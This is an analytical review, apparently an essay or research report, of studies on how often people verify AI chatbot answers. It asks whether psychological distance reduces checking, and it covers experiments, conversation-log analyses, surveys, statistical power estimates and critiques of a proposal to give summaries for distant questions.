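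Consistency over six questions in about 20 minutes doesn't imply a fixed habit either. Someone might decide at the first question how seriously to take the task and carry on that way. They could also follow a sensible rule, such as looking up anything unfamiliar, that would lead them to check all six of these questions but few of those they ask at work. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Only 33 said they always checked, though 82 had opened an outside site every time.

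People also say they check selectively in everyday use. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and only 14 said they always did. Respondents may have described themselves too favorably, but this group is very different from one in which nearly three quarters are at one extreme or the other.

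The setting can change behaviour too. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people answering factual questions with a chatbot's help. In the first, 16 people thought aloud as they worked, and the rate of clicking on sources was 64%. In the second, an online experiment with 308 people, it was 26%. The studies differed in several ways, but such a large gap suggests that checking is not a fixed trait. If an observer in the room can raise it this much, needing the answer for a flight next week might raise it too.

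### Trust and perceived difficulty

The next table shows what predicted whether participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues opened an outside site. The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. An odds ratio of 0.5 would mean that a change in the predictor halves the odds.

| Change | Odds ratio for opening an outside site | 95% interval |
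|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots one standard deviation higher | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Question seems one standard deviation harder for the chatbot | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Topic one standard deviation more familiar | 0.75 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Warm chatbot instead of neutral | 0.55 | 0.1 to 3.1 |
| Chatbot's answer correct instead of wrong | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.7 |

Trust was by far the best predictor of checking. Averaged over participants, the chance of opening an outside site was roughly three in four for people one standard deviation below average in trust and a little over one in three for people one standard deviation above. That chance was only about three percentage points higher when a question seemed harder for the chatbot.

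People with more trust in chatbots were also less likely to consult other AI tools, but more likely to send messages to the chatbot in the experiment. They may have asked for evidence in some of those messages, which counts as checking. Yazan and colleagues regard messaging the chatbot as a sign of over-reliance, because a chatbot that has just given a wrong answer is unreliable for checking that answer.

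Even if distance makes an answer more credible, the finding that people who trust chatbots check less doesn't show that distance reduces checking. One reason is that Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, by asking participants how far they agreed with statements such as "AI chatbots are dependable". By then, anyone who had looked up the answers could have found that half of them were wrong, while those who had looked nothing up had less reason for doubt. So the link between trust and checking may exist partly because checking lowered trust.

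Even if trust came first, the experiment measured it as a general opinion of chatbots, with one score per person. The result compares trusting people with distrustful people, who may also differ in patience or curiosity. Distance, by contrast, would have to make the same person find one answer more credible than another. Someone who distrusts chatbots might look up both next week's airport bus and next year's museum prices, despite finding the second answer more believable. In this experiment, 145 of the 199 participants behaved the same way for all six questions, though they presumably found some answers more convincing than others.

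The difficulty ratings test the premise more directly, because participants rated each question separately. They suggest that doubt about a particular answer leads to slightly more checking. However, participants gave these ratings after answering, so a website that contradicted the chatbot could have made the question seem harder. An experimenter could avoid this by asking for the rating before allowing anyone to search.

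#### Checking and the adoption of wrong answers

People were no more likely to open an outside site when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They had little way to tell the difference, since the correct and incorrect answers had similar structures and both came with working links.

Opening more outside sites didn't make people more accurate either. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, and a search often fails to reveal the mistake on such questions. One was about when a country first recognised internet access as a right. The answer to the question as worded is 2009, but some sources suggest 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they did no better on questions where they consulted more of these tools than usual, so the tools may not have been the reason.

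People can also over-rely on a chatbot more without visibly checking less. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, but warmth had no detectable effect on whether they opened an outside site. The interval for that effect is so wide that the true effect could be large in either direction. Still, an experiment on distance should record which answers people adopt as well as what they open.

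### Citations, expressed uncertainty and displayed reasoning

Other experiments varied the answer instead of the question. They show whether people check an answer less when they trust it more, as the fourth premise assumes.

Citations make checking easier, but most people don't click on them. In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, each participant received eight answers, four of which included three links each. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link and 45 clicked in all four tasks with links. This is close to the all-or-nothing pattern that Yazan and colleagues found, though far more people here never clicked.

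In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Some saw answers without citations, and others saw answers with one or five numbered citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Participants could hover over a number to see the web address, and the researchers counted this as a check. This is a very light check, since the address shows only where a claim might have come from.

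| Experiment | What counted as a check | Share of answers checked | Participants who never checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues | Opening a site other than an AI tool | 55% | 32% |
| Kim and colleagues | Clicking on a source | 26% | 61% |
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation | 10% | 58% |

The check that took the least effort was also the least common, so effort can't be the only explanation for these differences. Yazan and colleagues put a search button on every page, which may have prompted people to use it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a comparison of conversational AI systems, also found low rates of checking. ChatGPT's users were the most active, hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking on them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was high even for systems with less accurate references.

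Ding and colleagues found that citations made people trust answers more, even when the citations were random, although relevant ones had a larger effect. People also gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people check what they distrust, which the fourth premise requires. But participants rated the answers after they had the chance to hover over the citations, and seeing an irrelevant address would give anyone a reason to lower the rating.

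The number of citations provides a better test because the researchers assigned it at random. People who saw five citations were more likely to check than people who saw one, but trusted the answers about equally. People can therefore check more without trusting less. The simplest explanation for the extra checking is that people had more citations to hover over.

Sources can reduce over-reliance even though few people open them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when the chatbot gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 78% of participants agreed with it if it cited no sources, compared with 68% if it cited some. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who clicked on a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw the sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may be more careful in general, but reading the sources should also have helped,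 since they were real and mostly accurate.

#### When the chatbot expresses doubt

People may check a chatbot's answers more often when it admits doubt. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found that people looked at the source for 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. The pilot had only six participants, so it is very weak evidence about people in general.

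A larger experiment found that some displays of uncertainty have the opposite effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions and a chatbot that was wrong on four of them. Participants could check its answers by following links or using a search panel. One group saw no information about uncertainty, while another saw a diagram of the chatbot's reasoning with an uncertainty score for each step. The diagram reduced the share of questions on which people clicked a link from 56% to 32%, and the share on which they searched from 34% to 25%. Showing a single score for the whole answer, or highlighting uncertain words, had no significant effect on clicking or searching.

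The size of the drop in clicks is doubtful because the article gives an overall rate of 32% for people who saw the diagram, but also gives their rates as 12% when the answer was correct and 20% when it was wrong, which can't average to 32%. Still, people who saw the diagram said they relied on the chatbot more, which is consistent with the drop in the logs.

They checked less, but they were not measurably more confident in the chatbot's answers, and they were less confident in their own. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram to judge the answer and saw less need for other sources. If so, an experiment that measured only credibility would not have shown the drop in checking.

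#### When the chatbot shows its reasoning

Many chatbots now display the steps behind an answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people answers to factual questions with step-by-step reasoning that was correct or contained a mistake. Some versions ended with a sentence expressing confidence or hesitation. People accepted 96% of answers when the reasoning ended confidently and 84% when it ended hesitantly. They accepted 94% when the reasoning was correct and 86% when it was flawed. It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or at the press of a button.

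Participants in Sun and colleagues' experiment said they read the steps to see whether the logic was sound. This tests an answer, but only for mistakes a reader can spot without looking anything up. Most Americans would notice that one flawed explanation placed Miami in California, but a wrong opening time for a museum in Cairo would look no different from the right one. Sun and colleagues had no group that saw answers without reasoning and didn't record whether people consulted other sources, so we can't tell from their experiment whether reading the reasoning replaces other checks.

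Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without supporting explanations. Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. When sources were available, people clicked on them for about 24% of answers with an explanation and 28% of answers without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a clear difference would not have shown that credibility caused it, because an explanation also gives people information they might otherwise have looked for in the sources.

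### Stakes and familiarity

Distant questions often have lower stakes, and people say that stakes affect whether they check. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% said that an important or high-stakes subject prompts them to double-check. For medical advice, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot lacks confidence, compared with 59% for everyday needs such as recipes and trip planning.

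Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, about how to care for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a drug for high blood pressure. People trusted the medical answer less than the gardening answer (d = 0.25) and the mathematical one (d = 0.15). This fits the idea that high stakes make people more cautious, but the differences are small, and each topic had only one question. The medical answer also advised people to consult a healthcare professional, and that advice alone might make the chatbot seem less reliable.

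The experiment didn't record checking, and the participants had nothing personal at stake, since few of them were likely to be taking the drug. A fairer comparison would keep the question the same and change only the stakes, for instance by paying some people ten pence for a correct answer and others ten pounds.

Participants in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues checked often, and some mentioned being hesitant about AI for medical research. Their rate of clicking on links was 56%, compared with the 26% that Kim and colleagues found for trivia. The medical subject may not explain the difference, because Villavicencio and colleagues recruited only people with a degree and displayed the search tools prominently.

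In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants opened outside sites slightly less often for topics they considered familiar, though the difference could be chance. Nearly everyone found nearly all the topics unfamiliar, so the experiment had little power to detect an effect. People who felt familiar with a topic were also more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. If both patterns hold more generally, people would check distant subjects more because they are unfamiliar, which could partly hide any reduction in checking due to distance itself.

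Paying people more can raise the stakes in an experiment, but it can't easily reproduce the stakes of a real trip or illness. That is a reason to look at ordinary conversations as well, such as those Biswas and Lin studied, in which at least some users had something to lose.

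## What records of real use show about checking

Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 answers from real conversations, each paired with the user's next message. Among the messages that engaged with a checkable claim, 28.7% questioned the answer. This figure covers only what users typed into the chat, and other evidence suggests they do most of their checking elsewhere.

### How Biswas and Lin labelled the replies

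The conversations came from two collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people made public between April 2023 and October 2025, and Biswas and Lin used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to have recorded. The sample included 98,007 conversations, all in English.

An AI model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, classified pairs made up of an answer and the user's next message, using some of the earlier conversation as context. It first picked out the 368,644 pairs in which the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's message engaged with it. It then labelled each of those messages as checking (asking for evidence or confirmation), challenging (disputing the answer) or accepting (carrying on). A message that both asked for a source and offered a correction counted as challenging.

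To validate the model's labels, one person reviewed 200 replies from each category without seeing how the model had labeled them. The reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels. Nobody else reviewed the same replies, so it is unclear whether two people would agree on how to tell checking from challenging.

Errors in the accepting category matter most because it is by far the largest. If all the replies mislabelled as accepting actually questioned the answer, the true rate of questioning would be about 42% instead of 28.7%. If none of them did, and the replies mislabelled in the other two categories were actually acceptances, it would be about 26%.

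### How often users questioned answers

Users questioned 30.3% of answers in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. People may be more likely to publish a conversation in which the chatbot made an amusing mistake, which could explain some of the difference.

After a user had accepted one answer, their next message was a challenge 10.1% of the time and a check 8.2% of the time, so requests for evidence or confirmation probably make up less than half of the 28.7%. But a user who challenges an answer may have checked it first, for example by looking up the price of a visa before correcting it.

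About 31.9% of the answers invoked some outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33% contained an explicit web address that users could open. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to authority by matching phrases, and only two thirds of the roughly 20 matches they reviewed were correct, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. Users probably saw sources more often than the 1.33% suggests, because the saved conversations often lack the source panels that chatbots display beside an answer. In the records from Perplexity, a search service that cites its sources, about 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no source attached.

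Biswas and Lin found that checks, relative to acceptances, were about 10% more common after answers that expressed uncertainty, after adjusting for topic, chatbot, answer length and other differences. The pattern was much stronger in the six-person pilot by Sohn and colleagues, but the two studies measured different acts, and someone who sees a hedge in daily life may open another tab to check the answer.

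Users also seem less consistent in ordinary conversations than in the browser-extension experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where most people looked outside the chatbot either every time or never. Differences between conversations accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in whether a user's reply questioned the chatbot's answer. The comparison is loose because the records don't identify people, and the same person may question answers closely in one conversation and accept them in another.

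### Differences between topics

A second AI model sorted the conversations into seven topics based on the user's first message. Biswas and Lin don't report how often users checked answers in each topic, but the rates can be estimated from their later tables. For features such as hedges and disclaimers, the tables show how much more common checks and challenges were when the feature was present, both as a ratio and in percentage points. Rises from 10% to 12% and from 20% to 24% have the same ratio, 1.2, but the first is 2 percentage points and the second is 4, so the two figures together indicate the underlying rate. Different features give very similar estimates.

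| Topic | Checks (estimated share of qualifying replies) | Challenges (estimated share of qualifying replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Help | 13% | 22% |
| Seeking Information | 12% | 17% |
| Practical Guidance | 12% | 10% |
| Writing | 7% | 12% |

These rough estimates suggest that users asked for evidence or confirmation about equally often in Technical Help, Seeking Information and Practical Guidance. How often they challenged the answer varied more. This would fit with people mostly challenging an answer after it has failed. Someone who runs a chatbot's code finds out within seconds whether it works, while someone who follows its advice on sleeping better may not know for weeks.

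Biswas and Lin also identified the 10% of longer conversations in which users questioned answers most often, at least 70.6% of the time. These made up 14.0% of the longer conversations in Technical Help and 12.4% in Seeking Information, but only 5.2% in Writing, where some requests, such as one for a birthday poem, give users little to verify.

None of this reveals much about psychological distance, because every topic contains both near and distant questions. Practical Guidance, for example, could include a rash that appeared this morning and a pension that starts in 35 years. The topics also differ in stakes, familiarity and ease of checking, so even a large difference between them could have nothing to do with distance. The label depends on the first message, so a conversation that moves from a distant holiday to tomorrow's dentist appointment keeps the same topic. The records would be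 more useful if researchers recoded each question for distance.

### Checking that leaves no trace in the chat

Transcripts don't record the links people open, their Google searches or their questions to a pharmacist. These outside checks are probably more common than checks inside the chat. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, the most common ways of verifying an answer were looking up more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources, and reading what others had written about the topic. The least common were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots.

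Biswas and Lin also dropped every answer that got no reply, because they needed a reply to classify. A conversation normally ends with such an answer, so roughly 98,000 answers are missing, or about one in six. Conversations with only one question and one answer are missing entirely. Some of the users who left without replying were satisfied, some gave up, and some went to check the answer.

Because the data include only users who reply, they could hide a real effect of distance. Suppose one traveller flies to Cairo next week and another might go next year, and both ask a chatbot about visas. The first leaves the chat to check the embassy's website and doesn't come back. The second stays and asks about the pyramids. The second traveller's reply is recorded as accepting the visa answer, while the first traveller's check isn't recorded at all.

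Users may also stay silent when they think an answer is probably wrong but not worth arguing about. And people check answers they trust. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, people repeatedly described checking as a routine. One respondent usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data, but always checked the response anyway.

*The AI Fluency Index* (2026), by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, has the same limitation. Anthropic used AI classifiers to look for signs of careful use in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. About 12% of these conversations produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an app. In those conversations, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than in the others, and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

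One explanation is that people are less critical of work that looks finished. But Anthropic also suggests that facts may matter less in these tasks, or that users may test an artifact elsewhere. The last explanation is especially plausible for code, because running a program is usually a better test than asking the chatbot that wrote it whether it works. So a drop in visible checking doesn't necessarily mean that people check less, and the same would apply to any drop that researchers found for distant questions.

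### How often people open the sources

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who agreed to let the Pew Research Center monitor their devices throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google displays above the search results.

| What people did next | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
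|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a source cited in the Overview | 1% | not applicable |
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

People seem to open fewer pages when they have a summary. The differences in clicking on results and ending the session remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the search and for people's habits. But Google doesn't show Overviews at random, so searches that produce one may be easier to answer in a few sentences. The researchers also collected the search pages again in April, and some Overviews may have changed since participants saw them.

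The 1% is far below the 26% of answers for which people clicked on a source in the online experiment by Kim and colleagues. Participants in that experiment were trying to answer questions correctly, while many everyday searches aren't worth checking. Someone who wants to know an actor's age, for example, loses nothing if the summary is wrong by a year. The 1% therefore doesn't measure over-reliance. It also leaves out people who checked later, because Chapekis and colleagues recorded only the next page visited.

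In surveys, people report clicking much more often than browsing records show. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a six-country survey, 33% of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked on the links, and another 37% said they sometimes did. If a third of people clicked just one time in four, their clicks alone would produce a click rate of about 8%. The gap is large enough to suggest that people overestimate how often they click, even though the two studies cover different countries and browsing records give more weight to people who search a lot.

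Reported rates for chatbots are similar. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report for 2026 found that 42% of people who get news from chatbots say they always or often click through to the original source, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Only 44% of the chatbot users who click through do so to verify facts, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*. In a British survey, about a quarter of the people who used ChatGPT said they followed its links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). A trade body for publishers commissioned that survey, and publishers lose money when people don't click.

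### Do people check more when the subject is personal?

People say they check more when a mistake would matter. The Reuters Institute found that many users verify AI answers about health and politics with traditional sources. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 187 users, mostly German and Swiss, for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. A quarter said they decide whether to check based on the likely consequences of a mistake. One of them reported being more likely to check when an error would have a large impact, when they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, and when it seemed illogical. Apart from effort, these are roughly the factors that determine whether checking is worthwhile.

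A few participants said they skipped checks on simple facts, general knowledge or information that was irrelevant to them. This is the closest evidence on psychological distance in these surveys, and it again suggests that relevance matters.

The overall rates in such surveys are hard to believe. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always verified what a chatbot told them, compared with about 1% in the survey by Warren and colleagues. Ryser and colleagues recruited partly through their own university and showed participants an example of a chatbot's false answer, so participants may have wanted to appear careful. Some who claimed to verify everything also admitted relying on AI summaries uncritically. The article cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

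*Use of AI For Health Information and Advice* (2026), a poll of 1,343 American adults by the health policy organization KFF, found that 58% of those who had used AI for advice on their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% for mental health. Not all of these visits were checks on the AI's answer, because 41% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. People who didn't follow up didn't necessarily trust the answer either. About a fifth said a major reason for using AI was that they couldn't afford to see a provider, so cost may have kept them from checking. KFF didn't ask how often the same people check answers about history or geography, so the poll can't show whether they are more careful about their health.

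Warren and colleagues compared subjects by how important people thought it was to know that a chatbot lacked confidence, not by how often people checked. Legal matters (77%) and financial planning (72%) came close to medical advice, while relationship and family advice (58%) was level with recipes and trip planning. Few subjects are psychologically closer than one's own family, so closeness alone doesn't seem to make people want a warning. They may care more about whether a mistake would have serious consequences, or whether the question has a correct answer.

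## How large a distance effect would be and how to measure it

Researchers could measure whether people check answers to distant questions less, but the effect is probably small. Even if abstraction and checking were strongly linked, the extra abstraction that comes with distance in time would lower checking by only about 0.06 standard deviations. People who normally check 30% of answers would check about 27% instead.

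Distance may also reduce checking in other ways, but nobody has estimated by how much. A fall in checking from 30% to 25% is therefore a reasonable effect for an experiment to try to detect, though it is not a prediction.

### An adequate experiment

Suppose each participant is planning a city break and asks a chatbot which day a museum is closed. Half are travelling next week and half next year, and the trip date stays on the screen so that nobody forgets it. The chatbot gives everyone the same answer, word for word, except that it tells a random half the wrong day. The museum's website lists the correct day.

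The claim has to be identical in the near and far groups because people check some kinds of content much more than others. In *Verification Without Distrust*, 68% of 153 chatbot users said they always verified facts, and 37% said the same of creative ideas. A slightly higher share of general questions in the far group could easily produce a five-point difference in checking.

A study can easily keep the claim identical while varying time, likelihood (a booked trip or a possible one) or social distance (a trip for a friend or for a stranger). This is harder with spatial distance, because a place named in the claim has a fixed location. Researchers could recruit people in two distant cities and ask everyone about small towns near each city, so that every claim is near for one group and far for the other. They would still need to ask participants how familiar each town was.

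The experimenter could equalize the stakes by paying everyone the same amount, on the same day, for a correct answer. The loss from a mistake would then be equally close for both groups, which would remove any tendency to care less about later losses. Another group could receive the money when the trip would take place. Comparing the two arrangements would show how much of the effect comes from discounting the future.

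Researchers have to plant the errors, because current models make too few on questions like these. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions that chatbots had recently failed, but newer models could answer most of them, so the team had to write five of its six questions itself. A search often fails to answer those questions, so an experiment on distance should use claims that a single page can settle.

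Researchers should record every page participants open, not only clicks on the chatbot's own links. Those links made up 1% of the non-AI pages participants visited in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Researchers should also give participants a search tool they would normally use. In a pilot, participants ignored a button that opened DuckDuckGo and went to Google instead.

### Over-reliance or sensible economy

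Two differences in rates matter:

effect on checking = share of far answers checked − share of near answers checked

effect on over-reliance = share of wrong far answers adopted − share of wrong near answers adopted

The clearest sign of over-reliance would be a negative first number and a positive second one, on questions where a check was plainly worth making. Varying the payment would help identify such questions. Suppose the instructions say that the chatbot is wrong half the time, and a one-minute check exposes nine mistakes in ten. The check is then worth up to £2.25 when the payment is £5, but less than 5p when it is 10p. If people check far answers less only when the payment is 10p, they are sensibly saving effort, but if they also do so for £5, they are relying on the chatbot too much.

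Other results would need a different explanation. People might check answers to distant questions less without adopting more wrong ones, perhaps because they skip only checks that wouldn't have changed their minds. They might also adopt more wrong answers while checking just as often, as seems to happen with a warm chatbot. If they adopted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, distance would have made them more likely to agree with the chatbot in general, which helps when the chatbot is right.

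People can put less effort into checking and still rely on AI too little. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But they still gave the AI's predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident in their own information.

### How many participants it would take

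Statistical power is the chance that an experiment finds a significant effect when there is one. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two checking rates. For an outcome on a continuous scale, it is about 15.7 / d².

| Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
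| Checking falls from 30% to 25% | 1,250 |
| d = 0.08, the effect of time on abstraction in the multilab study | 2,450 |
| Checking falls from 30% to about 27% | 4,200 |
| d of about 1 | 16 |

The last row describes the groups in the original travel-planning experiment by Yang and colleagues. Each group had 16 people, so comparing one near group with one far group would reliably detect only a very large effect. Pooling the four dimensions gives 64 people per distance, which is enough to reliably detect a d of about 0.5.

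It is harder to study how often people adopt wrong answers. If each person answers one question and half the chatbot's answers are wrong, only half the participants provide data on this. The size of the effect also depends on how much checking helps. In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who clicked on a source were only 13 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. If checking helps only that much, a five-point fall in checking would lower accuracy by about 0.65 points, and detecting that would take roughly 70,000 people per group. If a single page could settle each claim, accuracy would fall by nearly five points, which a study of realistic size could detect.

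A study needs far fewer participants if each person answers questions about both near and far trips. When the near and far groups contain different people, chance differences in how much those people usually check can hide a small effect. Comparing people with themselves removes this problem. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, checks by the same person on two questions had a correlation of roughly 0.75. With that correlation, a study could detect a fall in checking from 30% to 25% with about 310 people who each answered one near and one far question, compared with 2,500 people who answered one question each. Each claim should be presented as near to half the participants and as far to the other half, so that nobody answers it twice.

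This calculation assumes that the effect stays the same size, but it may not. Only 27% of those participants checked some questions and not others. If the rest never changed their behaviour, the average would fall by five points only if the 27% fell by about 18. People who see both kinds of trip in one sitting may also guess the purpose of the experiment, or decide at the start how carefully to work and treat every question alike. Spreading the questions over several days, among unrelated ones, would make both problems less likely.

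### Coding conversation logs for distance

Existing chatbot logs are large enough to show very small differences. In several topics, about 12% of qualifying replies asked for evidence or confirmation. Detecting a fall from 12% to 11% would take about 16,000 replies per group. Biswas and Lin had 368,644 replies, so the main difficulty with logs is bias.

An AI model could label each question as near or far on the four dimensions, and two people could independently label a sample to check the model's labels. Many questions would have to be left unlabelled. For example, someone who asks whether Americans need a visa for Egypt doesn't reveal when they might go, and the log may not include where they live.

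Labelling errors would make a real effect look smaller. If 15% of the questions in each group belonged in the other, a true difference of five percentage points would appear as 3.5, and researchers would need about twice as many questions to detect it. A worse problem would arise if the labelling model tended to label vaguely worded questions as distant, because researchers could then mistake an effect of wording for an effect of distance.

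The labels for checking have errors too. Biswas and Lin didn't test what share of checks their model caught. If it missed more checks in one group than in the other, that alone could produce a difference. Logs also don't record any checking outside the chat. A better source would be a panel of volunteers who share both their chats and their browsing, as Pew's participants did for Google searches. Researchers could then compare near and far questions from the same person, although the questions would still differ in stakes and familiarity.

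### How many errors less checking would add

Even a real lapse in checking might add few mistakes. The rates in this example are invented.

| | Near questions | Far questions | Far questions, with near rate of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 1,000 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Share of answers checked | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Unchecked errors per 1,000 | 35 | 60 | 56 |

People would miss 25 more errors per 1,000 questions when the questions are far than when they are near. Only 4 of the 25 would come from less checking. The other 21 would occur even if people checked equally often, because the chatbot is wrong more often on far questions.

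The example assumes that every check reveals the mistake, which is too optimistic. If checks revealed only half of all mistakes, the lapse would add 2 errors instead of 4. The example also assumes that people are as likely to check a correct answer as a wrong one, which fits the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. Finally, it counts every mistake equally and treats an unchecked error as final, although someone who has a year before leaving may well discover it in that time.

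If people check five percentage points fewer answers, generally at most an additional 5% of the chatbot's wrong answers go unchecked. According to Popular Science's *Study*, an analysis in the New York Times found that Google's AI Overviews were accurate and reputably sourced about nine times in ten. If one answer in ten is wrong, the fall in checking leaves at most 5 more errors unchecked per 1,000 questions. That is a small risk for any one user, but for a service that answered 100 million distant questions a day, it would mean up to 500,000 more unchecked errors.

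### Whether chatbots make more mistakes about distant subjects

Most of the extra risk in the example comes from assuming that chatbots are less accurate on distant questions. Recent tests show they are less accurate on poorly documented subjects, which may be distant or near depending on who is asking.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages about BBC stories published that day. The chatbots correctly answered 79% of the questions in Hindi and 89% to 91% in each of English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, so there was no general penalty for foreign news.

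Over 70% of all errors occurred because the chatbot found no suitable source or found the wrong one. One Hindi article reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots relied on English sources that put the figure at 10–12%. Some of the Hindi gap also comes from the articles' subjects, since BBC Hindi publishes more local stories and chatbots do worse on local stories everywhere.

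Those questions were distant only for outsiders. One asked when and where a Lamborghini had crashed in Kanpur, which is a near subject for someone who lives there. If people in poorly documented places ask mostly about their own surroundings, their near questions could get more wrong answers than their distant ones. The invented rates would then be reversed for them.

Other tests show lower accuracy where documentation is thin. In *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of regional knowledge in many languages, leading models scored 14.5 points lower on facts found mainly in local sources than on widely documented regional facts. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found larger errors for countries with lower incomes and less internet access. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which models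 recalled events in the United States better than events in France or Brazil, so wealthier countries can be at a disadvantage too.

Model size matters a great deal for small languages. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on knowledge needed to teach children to read. The leading models scored above 90% in both English and Kiswahili, but the best model with under 10 billion parameters scored 91.7% in English and only 51.9% in Kiswahili. Translation into and out of less documented languages is improving. Average scores for these languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across the models in *M-GATE* (2026), and the best recent models reached about 0.74, compared with an average of 0.85 for major languages.

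The language of the question may also matter. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared about 80 models and found that they were generally more proficient in English but had better access to local knowledge in the local language. A British traveller who asks in English about a small town in Greece may therefore get a worse answer than a resident who asks in Greek.

People may also ask worse questions about places they don't know. A traveller who has never been to Cairo is probably more likely to ask about the wrong terminal or a ferry that doesn't exist. When Suzgun and colleagues put a subtle false premise in their questions, chatbots' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. Nobody seems to have measured how often people make such mistakes, but they could make chatbots less accurate on distant questions even when the subject is well documented.

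We can learn little about distance from the evidence on future events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the evidence on AI forecasting agents mixed and focuses mainly on whether they improve on simpler methods. *LEAF* (2026) has a more useful design because it tests predictions of the same event at six points as the outcome approaches. But a wrong forecast isn't necessarily a mistake that a check could have caught. Many questions about future plans also concern present facts, such as a visa rule, and the chatbot's answer is equally accurate whether the trip is next week or next year.

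### Summaries for distant questions and links for near ones

Yang and colleagues propose that search systems estimate the psychological distance of each question and use it to choose the form of the answer. The system would judge distance from the user's wording, since someone who mentions breakfast in a particular café is probably thinking more concretely than someone who mentions a romantic holiday in France. It could also ask when the trip is or who is going. Near questions, such as where to eat locally, would get a list of web results, while distant ones, such as where to travel some day, would get a summary.

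There is a reasonable case for this. Somebody choosing between countries has little use for a bus timetable, and the participants with distant trips rated the chatbot as easier to use, more useful and more enjoyable than web search. Current prices and weather are also the kind of information that a chatbot without web access gets wrong. Yang and colleagues also want the system to make the limitations of its summaries clear.

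The danger is that people would get ready-made answers instead of sources on questions they may already be less inclined to check. In Pew's browsing data, people clicked on search results about half as often when the page had an AI summary. That comparison wasn't randomized, but if switching to summaries halved the checking of far questions in the invented example, from 25% to 12.5%, unchecked errors would rise from 60 to 70 per 1,000, and the system's design would do more harm than the lapse in checking it was responding to.

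The system would probably also misjudge distance. Distance barely changes how abstractly people think, so vague wording is poor evidence that a subject is distant. For example, someone with stomach pain might ask what is good for digestion and get a general summary. Matching the level of detail to the question can also make an answer seem more credible, as it did in the team's later experiment, without making it more accurate.

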